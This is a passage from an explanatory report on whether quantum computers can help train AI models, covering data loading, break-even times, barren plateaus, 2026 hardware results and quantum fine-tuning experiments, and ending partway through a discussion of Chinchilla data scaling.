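The severity of the loading problem depends on the machine's speed. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or 2.4 × 10^14 bits at two bytes per token. Hoefler and colleagues assume that loading each bit takes one quantum operation, so their hypothetical machine would take in a billion bits per second if all 10,000 of its logical qubits loaded data at the same time. An Nvidia A100 chip takes in 10,000 times as many bits per second.

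| Loading speed | Time for one pass through 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| A100 chip, 10^13 bits per second | 24 seconds |
| Imagined quantum computer, all 10,000 logical qubits loading | 2.8 days |
| The same machine, 10 logical qubits loading (a million bits per second) | 7.6 years |

Many quantum algorithms have to load the data again for each run, because measurement destroys the quantum state and quantum mechanics doesn't allow an unknown state to be copied beforehand. They also need many runs to get a precise answer. Loading the data once would take 2.8 days, which would hardly matter in a training run of several months, but loading it for a hundred runs would take 280 days.

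Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will be practical for problems that need a lot of computation on little data. That makes quantum computing and big data a particularly poor match, although popular accounts often present them together.

### Ordinary algorithms that use the same shortcut

Some proposals avoid the loading problem by assuming that the data is already stored in a special data structure, from which a quantum computer can quickly prepare the right state. In 2016, Kerenidis and Prakash used this assumption in an algorithm for recommending products. The algorithm works on a matrix of m users and n products, and assumes that a small number of underlying tastes explains most preferences. According to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), its running time grew with the logarithm of m × n, an exponential improvement on the best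 method for ordinary computers at the time.

Two years later, Ewin Tang removed the exponential gap in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018). The data structure that prepares the quantum state also lets an ordinary computer sample entries at random, favoring large ones. These samples are enough to estimate many quantities without reading all the data.

Suppose a computer has to multiply two long lists, x and y, entry by entry and add up the products. It can pick an entry i with probability x_i² / |x|², where |x|² is the sum of the squares in x, and record the value |x|² × y_i / x_i. The average of many recorded values approaches the right answer. For x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 2), the computer records 8.33 with probability 9/25 and 12.5 with probability 16/25. The expected average is 11, which matches the exact answer, 3 × 1 + 4 × 2. The number of samples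 depends on the precision required, not directly on the length of the lists.

Researchers call such a replacement "dequantization" and have since found others. It works mainly for matrices that a few underlying patterns can describe, so it does not remove Harrow and colleagues' exponential speedup for sparse matrices in general. Even where dequantization works, *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) puts the quantum version's remaining advantage at a fourth power, which could be valuable if the data structure could be built efficiently.

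### Searching with a quadratic speedup

Grover's algorithm, from 1996, finds a marked item among N possibilities in about 0.79 × √N steps, or about 785 steps for a million possibilities. Checking them one at a time takes N/2 steps on average. With four possibilities, each starts with an amplitude of 1/2, and the algorithm needs only one step. It makes the marked item's amplitude negative, which lowers the average of all four to 1/4, and then reflects every amplitude about that average. The three unmarked amplitudes fall to 0, and the marked one rises from −1/2 to 1. A measurement then finds the marked item with certainty.

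Blind search would take far too long to train a neural network, even with the quadratic speedup from Grover's algorithm. A tiny model with 100 parameters of 16 bits each has 2^1600 possible settings, and Grover's algorithm would need around 2^800 steps to search them, which is more than 10^240. Ordinary training avoids this search by calculating which way to adjust each parameter. Quadratic speedups could help only with smaller tasks, such as some kinds of optimization and random sampling.

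Even there, the slower hardware has to catch up first. Suppose the quantum computer calls some function M times and each call takes t_Q seconds. The ordinary method needs M^k calls of t_C seconds each, shared among S chips, with k = 2 for a quadratic speedup. Babbush and colleagues show that the two methods take equally long when the quantum computer has run for

T = t_Q × (t_Q × S / t_C)^(1/(k − 1))

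If each call is a single operation, t_Q is 10^−4 seconds for a quantum computer with 10^4 operations per second, and t_C is 10^−15 seconds for an H100. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer would catch up with one H100 after 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. Catching up with 100,000 H100s would take 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years.

A useful function also takes far more than one operation. Running a model with a billion parameters on one token takes about 2 billion operations, and the break-even time grows in proportion to the number of operations.

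| Speedup | One operation per call, against one chip | One operation per call, against 100,000 chips | Billion-parameter model per call, against one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (k = 2) | 116 days | 32,000 years | 630 million years |
| Cubic (k = 3) | 32 seconds | 2.8 hours | 2,000 years |
| Quartic (k = 4) | 0.5 seconds | 22 seconds | 29 years |

Babbush and colleagues estimated how long a quantum computer would have to run simulated annealing, an optimization method, to overtake a classical computer on a problem with 512 variables. With a quadratic speedup, it would take 320 days to overtake a single processor core and 880 years to overtake a parallel system a thousand times faster. With a quartic speedup, it would take less than five hours to overtake even a system a million times faster than the single core. They advise researchers to look for speedups larger than quadratic.

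Quantum computers would compare better if the ordinary calculation could not be split up. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that a strictly sequential function would slow a chip about 100,000-fold, but they regard this case as extremely unrealistic. The matrix arithmetic in neural networks is easy to share among multipliers, so the case doesn't apply to them.

### Trainable quantum circuits

A quantum computer could itself serve as the model, instead of speeding up an existing calculation. Its circuit would contain operations with adjustable angles, which are the model's parameters. The input sets the starting state, the circuit transforms it, and a measurement gives a result. The computer repeats this many times and averages the results to estimate the loss. An ordinary computer then uses the estimate to adjust the angles. Researchers often call such a circuit a quantum neural network.

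Adjusting the circuit's angles takes a lot of computation. Ordinary training can work out how every parameter affects the loss with about twice the computation of the original prediction. The usual quantum method estimates the loss at two different values of each angle, so a circuit with a billion angles would need two billion estimates for every training step, and each estimate would have to be averaged over many runs.

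Jarrod McClean and colleagues described a worse problem in *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (2018). If a circuit is deep and its angles start out random, the loss hardly changes in any direction, and the slope shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, so training has no signal to follow. *Layerwise learning for quantum neural networks* (2020) notes that the gradient is almost zero across large areas that contain neither a local nor a global minimum, so a flat region doesn't mean that training has found a solution.

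The cause is the enormous number of amplitudes. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* that the loss measures the overlap between two objects in an exponentially large space. Two random directions in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero whatever the circuit's angles are.

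Suppose the typical square of the slope halves with each additional qubit. Random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so a computer with n qubits needs around 2^n runs to detect the slope. For 50 qubits, that is about 10^15 runs. At 10,000 runs per second, detecting a single slope would take more than 3,500 years.

Better optimization methods don't solve this. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) points out that methods that use higher-order derivatives, or no derivatives at all, leave the landscape just as flat. Gradients can also vanish in ordinary deep networks, but a classical computer can calculate a small gradient directly and rescale it, while a quantum computer has to estimate it from measurements with random outcomes.

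Designers can avoid barren plateaus by keeping the circuit shallow and measuring only a few qubits at a time, building in symmetries of the problem, or starting from carefully chosen angles. Cerezo and colleagues examined widely used designs that do this and found that the same restrictions made the loss easy to simulate on ordinary computers. To prove that a circuit has no plateau, researchers usually show that the relevant part of the calculation stays within a small part of the huge space. An ordinary computer can then track only that part, although in some cases it first needs data from a quantum computer.

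Their evidence comes from case studies and doesn't rule out every trainable circuit. A good starting point might lie in a region with useful slopes even if most of the landscape is flat. The researchers constructed a circuit that avoids both problems, though it is highly contrived. They also acknowledge that circuits could do better on larger machines than theory predicts. There is some precedent in neural networks, which worked well long before anyone could explain why.

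### Error-corrected hardware in 2026

Quantum hardware has improved greatly, but useful calculations remain far out of reach. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) measured the longest calculation that leading machines could complete with acceptable accuracy. They compared this with what two standard problems require: breaking RSA-2048 encryption by factoring, and finding an energy level of FeMoco, a molecule important in nitrogen fixation.

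| Machine or problem | Operations in one calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 1,504 | 303 |
| Quantinuum Helios, error-corrected | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed for RSA-2048 | 250 million | 5,700 |
| Needed for FeMoco | 340 million | 800 |

The gap in length is a factor of about 100,000. Error correction still made Helios worse in this test, because the extra operations introduced more errors than the small code could remove. But Proctor and colleagues chose that code for its simplicity and say the machine can do better. If past trends continued, machines would reach the required length between 2050 and 2070. Some companies aim for the early 2030s, which would require progress about four times as fast.

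The strongest recent evidence for faster progress also comes from Helios. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored one logical qubit in 13, then 37, then 73 physical qubits. Each increase in size reduced the error rate about 12-fold, and the largest version had 5 errors per million rounds of correction. That last figure is based on only three failures in 29,000 trials, so the true rate could easily be twice as high.

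Quantinuum (2026) announced the result as five errors in a million operations and said it supported the company's plan for fault-tolerant computing by 2029. But the experiment measured how well the qubit kept its state between rounds of correction. The team tested logical operations only with the smaller codes, and the best error rate was about 7 in 100,000. The team did not test the harder type of gate that a general-purpose quantum computer needs.

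IBM and the University of Chicago have used more logical qubits. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports that their machine used 70 of them to run a calculation with 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 of the harder gates in that time. According to *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), the paper on the experiment, the method detects errors and discards the affected runs, which becomes impractical for long calculations because almost every run contains an error. Rojas, however, describes the qubits as error-corrected. The task was to draw random samples from a circuit that ordinary computers cannot practically simulate, and it has no direct use in AI.

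With 10,000 logical qubits and 100,000 rounds of correction per second, the quadratic search that takes 116 days to catch up with one chip would have about 10^16 opportunities for error. If the error rate kept falling 12-fold with each increase in code size, each logical qubit would need around 1,100 physical qubits, and the whole machine would need about 11 million, compared with the 98 in Helios.

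Helios is also slow, at 303 operations per second. Babbush and colleagues expect large machines based on trapped ions, the technology Helios uses, to run about 100 times slower than those based on superconducting circuits. Because the break-even time for a quadratic speedup is proportional to the square of t_Q, a machine 100 times slower would take 10,000 times as long to break even, over 3,000 years instead of 116 days.

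### What could change these sums

Faster logical operations would divide the break-even time by the square of the speedup. If they became a thousand times faster, the quantum search would match one chip after 10 seconds and 100,000 chips after 12 days. Babbush and colleagues think such an improvement would probably take a major breakthrough. Hoefler and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold even if hardware improves by several orders of magnitude, because their assumptions heavily favour the quantum computer. These times also assume that each function call takes one operation, and useful functions take far more. If each call ran a billion-parameter model, the thousandfold faster machine would still need more than 600 years to match one chip.

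The resources needed for error correction are clearly falling. In 2019, researchers estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits, and by 2025 better methods had cut the estimate to under a million. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) puts a FeMoco calculation at 6,808 qubits and 23.6 hours, using qubits designed to suppress one type of error in hardware. Nobody has built a machine of that kind and size yet.

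New algorithms could matter more than better hardware. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) count at least 70 quantum algorithms with a scaling advantage. They consider many of these useful for AI and expect many more to be found. Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory and so has an interest in the field's success, but in 2020 he was also one of the researchers who warned against relying on quadratic speedups. Researchers are also still working on the loading problem. One new method is quantum oracle sketching, but its inventors say in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that it has no immediate use for large language models.

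The exponential speedups for simulating molecules and materials are more promising because these simulations need little input and produce short answers. Spiropulu and Neven suggest using the results as training data for chemistry models. A quantum computer would then improve the data, but AI chips would still do the training.

Replacing those chips is much harder. In five months, a quantum computer running at 10^4 operations per second could perform about 1.3 × 10^11 operations. To match the Grok 4 run in that time, an algorithm would need to use about 4 × 10^15 times fewer operations than ordinary training. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would allow less than one multiplication per hundred tokens.

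## What quantum machine learning has shown so far

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the company's own TPUs, which are conventional chips, as the training hardware for that model. Google runs both a leading AI laboratory and a leading quantum one, so it would be a likely candidate if any developer trained its main models on quantum computers.

A model card describes how one finished model was trained. It would not mention a small quantum experiment during development, or a quantum simulation whose results ended up in the training data, and many developers disclose less than Google. The lack of any such report therefore doesn't prove that nobody has tried, but it is better evidence that quantum computers don't do a large share of the work. Even the fastest quantum computers perform far fewer operations per second than a single AI chip. A company with a quantum method that sped up its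 AI work would also have commercial reasons to announce it. Yet Spiropulu and Neven wrote in 2026 that AI and quantum computing "remain largely distinct technologies".

Researchers have nevertheless run many machine-learning experiments on small quantum computers, and many more on ordinary computers that simulate them.

### Tests on ordinary data

Papers from a few years ago gave the impression that quantum models were already ahead of classical ones. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) collected 55 papers on quantum machine learning with the word "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three found that it did not.

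The researchers then tested 12 influential quantum models on 160 small datasets, in simulations of at most 18 qubits. Standard classical models did better overall. The researchers also tested versions of the quantum models without entanglement, a link between qubits that makes it impossible to describe each one separately. An ordinary computer may need 2^n amplitudes to track n entangled qubits, but only two per qubit if they aren't entangled. Most of the models did about as well without entanglement, so their performance did not depend on the part that is hard to simulate.

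Selective publication may explain some of the earlier enthusiasm. In a thought experiment by Bowles and colleagues, classical models score 0.65 on average and quantum models only 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A hundred researchers each try 20 quantum designs and publish the best. The best of 20 random draws lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so the published quantum scores average

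0.55 + 1.87 × 0.1 ≈ 0.74

and seem to beat the classical models, although nobody has cheated.

Researchers also have to shrink their data to fit small quantum machines. Many use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, which is far too many for most quantum experiments. If they reduce the images to 4 × 4 pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training set, so a model can score well by memorizing the training set.

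*Matched but Not Better* (2026) is a more careful comparison of two quantum classifiers with five tuned classical ones on six clinical datasets, using the same inputs and the same splits between training and test data. One of the quantum classifiers uses a quantum kernel, in which the computer encodes two patients' records as quantum states and measures how similar the states are. An ordinary program then classifies the patients by these similarities. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The quantum kernel scored 0.006 lower than the matching classical method (95% confidence interval from 0.017 lower to 0.004 higher). On one dataset, from the American health survey NHANES, it scored 0.076 lower than the best classical model. Neither quantum classifier significantly beat any classical one.

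Other studies report a few quantum wins. *How Quantum Is the Advantage?* (2026) compared models for detecting network intrusions. Well-tuned classical models matched or beat the quantum ones in overall detection on all four datasets. But on one dataset, a small hybrid quantum-classical model with four qubits caught more attacks than the best classical model when both had a false-alarm rate of 1%. The result held up after correction for multiple testing, but it still needs confirmation on real quantum hardware. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (2026) tested financial prediction. A quantum model was the best at forecasting the volatility of one Turkish share but slightly behind on the S&P 500 and Apple. An unrelated 2026 paper with the same title compared five pairs of classifiers and two pairs of reinforcement-learning methods. The classical methods performed better throughout and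 trained much faster.

The field has no standard test to settle such differences. According to *Quantum Circuit-Based Learning Models* (2026), some researchers compare a quantum model with a separate classical one, others replace only the quantum component with a classical one, and others remove the quantum component. The choice of comparison matters a great deal in experiments that combine a small quantum circuit with a large language model.

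### Language models with quantum parts

According to Global Times' *China’s homegrown superconducting quantum computer completes world’s first fine-tuning* (2025), Chinese scientists fine-tuned a billion-parameter language model in April 2025 on Origin Wukong, a 72-qubit quantum computer. Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset for a particular purpose. The newspaper reported that the model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 68% to 82%, and that the method still worked with 76% fewer parameters.

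The technical paper, *Quantum-Enhanced LLM Efficient Fine Tuning* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes a smaller role for the quantum computer. Its fine-tuning results came from simulated quantum circuits, and Wukong ran the finished model. The paper's hybrid method freezes a model of about 7 billion parameters and trains small added parts, one of them a quantum circuit. The main comparison was with LoRA, a common method that also freezes the model but adds only ordinary matrices. The hybrid method trained 0.30 million parameters, compared with 1.26 million for LoRA.

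With 3,000 samples of counselling dialogue, the loss on held-out samples was 1.600 for LoRA and 1.494 for the hybrid. A second control, QuanTA, reached 1.517 without a quantum circuit. Neither comparison isolates the circuit's contribution, because the hybrid also differs from both controls in its non-quantum parts.

The test sets contained only 30 to 100 samples. In mathematics, the model answered 100% of questions correctly on Wukong, 93% in the simulator and 97% with LoRA. These percentages are consistent with a 30-question test, where the best and worst results would differ by two questions. There is also no good reason for a noisy chip to beat a simulation of the same circuit, so chance is the most likely explanation.

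The American company IonQ trained a much smaller language model, with about 110 million parameters, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. In *Quantum Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Kim, Mei and colleagues (2025) froze the model and replaced the small classifier on top with a quantum circuit, which they simulated on GPUs.

| Classifier | Trainable parameters | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
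| Logistic regression | 769 | 89.06% |
| Support vector classifier | 296 | 89.56% |
| Smallest neural network | 1,538 | 91.05% |
| Largest neural network | 148,034 | 91.44% |
| Simulated quantum circuit, 14 qubits | 886 | 92.70% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model | about 110 million | 93.62% |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that their quantum circuit scored 3.14 percentage points higher than the support vector classifier. It scored 1.26 points higher than the best neural network, and ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model beat them all. The circuit needed few parameters to reach its accuracy of 92.70%, but that figure is the best result from a search over many settings.

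A year later, *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (Knitter, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such circuits on an IonQ quantum computer after training them in simulation. With 18 qubits, the machine classified 90.8% of 250 reviews correctly, compared with 89.56% for the best classical baseline. That difference of about three reviews is smaller than the standard error of 1.8 percentage points. A noise filter raised the result to 91.2%, but the researchers chose its settings using the same 250 reviews and acknowledge that this makes the figure an upper bound. They did not include the neural networks that had been the stronger baselines in the first study.

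Knitter and colleagues also estimate that beyond about 34 qubits the quantum computer would use less energy than a GPU. But the GPU in this comparison has to simulate the quantum circuit, which nobody needs to do to classify film reviews. For the 18-qubit result, the machine ran a circuit with 63 two-qubit gates 20,000 times per review. By the researchers' rough figure of 0.9 milliseconds per gate, these gates alone take

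63 × 0.0009 × 20,000 ≈ 1,130 seconds

or 19 minutes. At 5 kilowatts, that is about 1.6 kilowatt-hours for one review. Logistic regression scored 1.7 points lower with fewer than a thousand multiplications.

Two 2026 experiments by the Spanish company Multiverse Computing used larger models. In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) added a step that rotates the numbers in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B in groups of four. They trained the 6,144 new parameters on ordinary hardware, and perplexity fell by 1.4%, from 8.877 to 8.752. Scores on general-knowledge tests hardly changed. A quantum chip can perform each rotation with two qubits, but an ordinary chip can do the same with 16 multiplications. On IBM's quantum hardware, the 1,024 rotations for the first token took just over three minutes.

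The company's second experiment has the most informative controls. In a 30-billion-parameter model made of 48 similar blocks of layers, *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2026) replaced eight consecutive blocks with one module made of small quantum circuits and ordinary connections. The eight blocks held 16% of the model's parameters, while the module had only 145,281 trainable parameters. Perplexity stayed within about 1% of the original.

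Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage. The module did better on unseen text when they switched off the entanglement or when they froze the circuits at random angles, though they ran these controls from only one or two random starts. An ordinary neural network with the same number of parameters did a few percent better in nearly every comparison. The model probably kept working after the replacement because trained language models are redundant and can lose whole blocks with little damage.

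### Quantum-inspired software

Some products with "quantum" in their description do not need a quantum computer. Quantum-inspired software, such as QuanTA and Tang's recommendation algorithm, uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on ordinary chips.

A common tool is the tensor network, which physicists developed to describe many particles economically. In AI, it can replace a large matrix with a chain of small blocks of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for instance, holds 16.8 million numbers. Since 4,096 = 16 × 16 × 16, three blocks can share the work, each handling 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of row and column. If eight links join each block to the next, the chain needs

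256 × 8 + 8 × 256 × 8 + 8 × 256 = 20,480

numbers. It can represent only matrices with a fairly simple structure, and additional links make it more accurate but also larger. Aizpurua and colleagues used CompactifAI, a program of this kind, to shrink a small language model from 135 million parameters to 94.8 million. Its perplexity rose from 24.1 to 35.3 before they repaired part of the damage.

If this kind of compression makes a model cheaper to run, the gain comes from better algorithms. The consultancy Gartner (2026) believes vendors who advertise "quantum AI" usually mean quantum-inspired or hybrid methods, and predicts that no large-scale business use of AI will run on quantum hardware by 2028.

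### Learning from quantum data

The case for quantum computers is much stronger when the data itself is quantum. In a conventional experiment, physicists measure each copy of a quantum state as it arrives and analyse the results on an ordinary computer. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) proves that a quantum machine that stores the states in quantum memory and processes them there can learn some properties from exponentially fewer experiments.

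Some of these savings come from measuring several copies together. An experimenter can't precisely measure two properties of a qubit, called X and Z, at the same time, because measuring one disturbs the other. But a single joint measurement on two identical copies can give both the product of the two X values and the product of the two Z values. Averaged over many pairs, these products give the squares of the average X and the average Z. A group of n qubits has 4^n such properties. The joint measurement covers all of them, while measurements on single copies cover only a small fraction at a time.

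According to Spiropulu and Neven, researchers have already demonstrated the advantage on today's noisy processors. To use it with real sensors, engineers still need a way to transfer a quantum state from the sensor to the computer without measuring it. Spiropulu and Neven also describe a calculation on Google's Willow chip that tracks how information spreads through a quantum system and can help determine the structure of molecules from magnetic resonance data. They call it the first AI-relevant algorithm on which a quantum computer outperformed classical supercomputers. Google and the University of California, Berkeley, have so far applied the approach to small organic molecules.

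Ordinary machine learning can be hard to beat, even on quantum problems. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and Mohseni, 2021) showed that a classical model with enough examples can predict the answers to some problems that are hard for a classical computer to calculate directly. A quantum computer that is better at calculating the answers to a problem is therefore not always better at learning to predict them.

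### An exponential saving in memory

Language models learn from text, which is ordinary data. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that quantum computers can have an exponential advantage on ordinary data too, but mainly in memory rather than time.

Zhao and colleagues consider a computer that sees random examples one at a time and does not store them. The examples could be film reviews labelled as positive or negative, each described by D features, such as the words it contains. A quantum computer whose size grows only with a power of log D can learn to classify the reviews from a number of examples roughly proportional to N, the number of reviews. A classical computer with memory of order D^0.99 can't learn to do so from that many examples. They proved similar results for systems of linear equations and for finding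 the main direction in which data varies.

The method, quantum oracle sketching, builds access to the data gradually. An amplitude can turn in small steps, like the hand of a clock, and a 180-degree turn reverses its sign. Suppose an algorithm needs the sign reversed for every input labeled 1. Each time an example with such an input arrives, the computer turns that input's amplitude slightly and discards the example. If every input appears about 100 times, turns of 1.8 degrees add up to roughly 180. The inputs don't all appear equally often, which causes an error proportional to N/M for M examples drawn from N possible inputs.

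The finished set of turns is good for one query, meaning one use of the whole dataset in superposition. An algorithm with Q queries and a total error of ε needs about

M = N × Q² / ε

examples. With a million inputs, 100 queries and an error of 0.1, that is about 10^11, leaving out constant factors. A special measurement technique then extracts a small classical model that can label new reviews.

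To show that classical computers can't match this, Zhao and colleagues constructed a task that scatters each useful piece of information over blocks of N examples. A computer with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next, so after M examples it has combined at most about S × M/N bits. If the task requires Q_C bits, S must be at least about Q_C × N/M. If the classical computer gets as many examples as the quantum computer uses, this minimum is Q_C/Q² bits, ignoring the error term. For some tasks Q_C is almost as large as N while Q stays constant, so the classical computer needs an enormous memory.

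The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture about computation, and it holds even if the classical computer has unlimited time. It requires the data to consist mostly of zeros and to meet the condition-number requirement that also applies to Harrow and colleagues' algorithm. New examples must also not lie too close to the boundary between the classes. The lower bound applies to methods that must work on all data of this kind, including specially constructed hard cases. A method tailored to real film reviews might need much less memory.

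In theory, a classical computer with enough memory for the whole dataset needs about as much time as the quantum computer. Zhao and colleagues say it may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. If the data keeps changing while the underlying rule stays the same, the quantum computer also needs less time and fewer examples, but only compared with classical computers that are short of memory.

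In tests on real film reviews and genetic data, the researchers estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. They derived the quantum performance from their theorems because nobody can run such a calculation yet. The absolute saving is modest, since a million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each, a tiny fraction of one H100's memory.

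The saving grows quickly with the amount of data. According to a calculation in Quantum Frontiers, 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but only with a dataset and running time on the same scale. A more practical use might be in particle physics, where the Large Hadron Collider produces so much data that researchers keep perhaps one event in 100,000.

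Training a language model is a different problem from those with proven results, which concern linear methods and produce a very compact model. A language model has many nonlinear layers and up to trillions of parameters. Reading the data would also take too long. Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical machine performs 10,000 operations per second, so a single operation for each of 15 trillion tokens would take 48 years. Zhao and colleagues think many of the operations could run in parallel, but they have not yet worked out the full running time at the circuit level.

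### The argument that the two fields will merge

Spiropulu and Neven expect these obstacles to be overcome. They argue that the laws of physics determine which operations any information-processing system can perform, and that the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful of these operations. They predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time the field is 100 years old, around the 2050s.

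Spiropulu and Neven's most ambitious example is a quantum algorithm for training certain neural networks. If the number of parameters grows with the number of training examples n, ordinary training needs about t × n² steps for t passes through the data, while the quantum algorithm would need n + t × log n. For a trillion examples and 100 passes, ordinary training would take 10^26 steps and the quantum algorithm about 10^12. But the quantum algorithm depends on a memory that can deliver data in superposition, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to build one with error correction at a reasonable cost.

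They also point out that, as with neural networks, only trials will show how well quantum models work. Realistic trials need larger machines, and the small benchmarks can't rule out that quantum models will do better than expected. The argument from physics is weaker. It implies that a quantum computer can do everything an ordinary one can and some things much faster, but not that learning from text or code is one of those things. Spiropulu and Neven themselves attribute the AI boom so far to progress in ordinary hardware and to large datasets.

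### What AI does for quantum computing

AI currently helps quantum computing much more than the reverse. For example, Google's AlphaQubit is a decoder, the program that identifies likely errors during error correction. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its developers can simulate as many errors as they like, so they first trained it on simulated examples and then fine-tuned it on data from a real quantum processor. Spiropulu and Neven report that it had lower error rates than the best human-designed decoders.

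AI also helps engineers calibrate quantum processors, which have many interacting control settings, and inspect chips for manufacturing faults. Google is exploring whether a model trained on earlier designs and their measured performance can improve new quantum chips.

AI may also help researchers find new quantum algorithms. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, writes and refines programs for hard optimization problems on ordinary computers. Spiropulu and Neven suggest extending it to search for efficient quantum circuits for problems that ordinary computers can't practically solve.

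## How much the volume of data contributes

Larger training sets have clearly improved AI models, but there is no clear evidence yet that quantum computers have. More data also takes more compute, because the compute needed for training is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6 × N × D). For a model with 70 billion parameters, every additional trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 12 days on a thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

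### How fast training sets have grown

Bengio and colleagues put the growth of training sets at about 2.5× a year. The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports 2.4× a year (95% confidence interval 1.9× to 3.0×), based on a trend fitted to about 80 language models. Epoch AI has also published a higher rate of 3.7× for language models. Since training compute grows about 5× a year, data growth of 2.5× leaves enough compute to double the size of models each year, while 3.7× leaves enough for only a 35% increase.

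Figures for individual models come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), Villalobos and colleagues, and Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). OpenAI and Google did not report training set sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the largest sets may be missing from these figures.

| Model | Year | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
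|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |

From GPT-3 to Llama 3, the number of training tokens grew 50-fold in four years, or about 2.7× a year, while the number of parameters used per token fell. Developers made this shift largely because of one experiment at DeepMind.

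### The Chinchilla experiment

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use extra compute mainly to train larger models. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Most of the large models that followed were therefore trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

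Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this advice came from a flaw in the experiments. Training works best if the adjustments to the parameters shrink gradually and become small just as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, so results from the middle of a run underestimated how well a model could do with the data used up to that point. This contributed to the preference for large models.

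The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and matched the schedule to the length of each run. They estimated the best balance in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each and noted which had the lowest loss at every level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Small models lacked parameters and large ones ran out of compute after too few tokens, so the lowest loss lay in between.
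- They fitted the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the results.

All three methods showed that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. The best number of tokens grew with compute to the power of 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54, depending on the method, compared with 0.27 in the earlier study. In practice, this means about 20 tokens per parameter.

The team estimated that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would make the best use of the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's largest model. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, with Chinchilla doing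 worse on only four tasks.

This is good evidence that Gopher had too little data for its size, but it compares only two large models. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and its larger training set was more likely to include some test material. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the tests where they thought such leakage was likely. The gain also didn't come from volume alone, since the team offset the extra tokens by cutting the number of parameters by three quarters.

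### How much loss comes from limited data

The scaling law shows how much Chinchilla would have gained from still more text. With the published constants, it gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a model with 70 billion parameters (N) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. The first term is the floor, the second comes from the model's limited size, and the third comes from limited data. Limited data therefore accounts for about two thirds of the loss above the floor.

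That share is probably too high. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Its constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The DeepMind team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the fit worse. The corrected formula is

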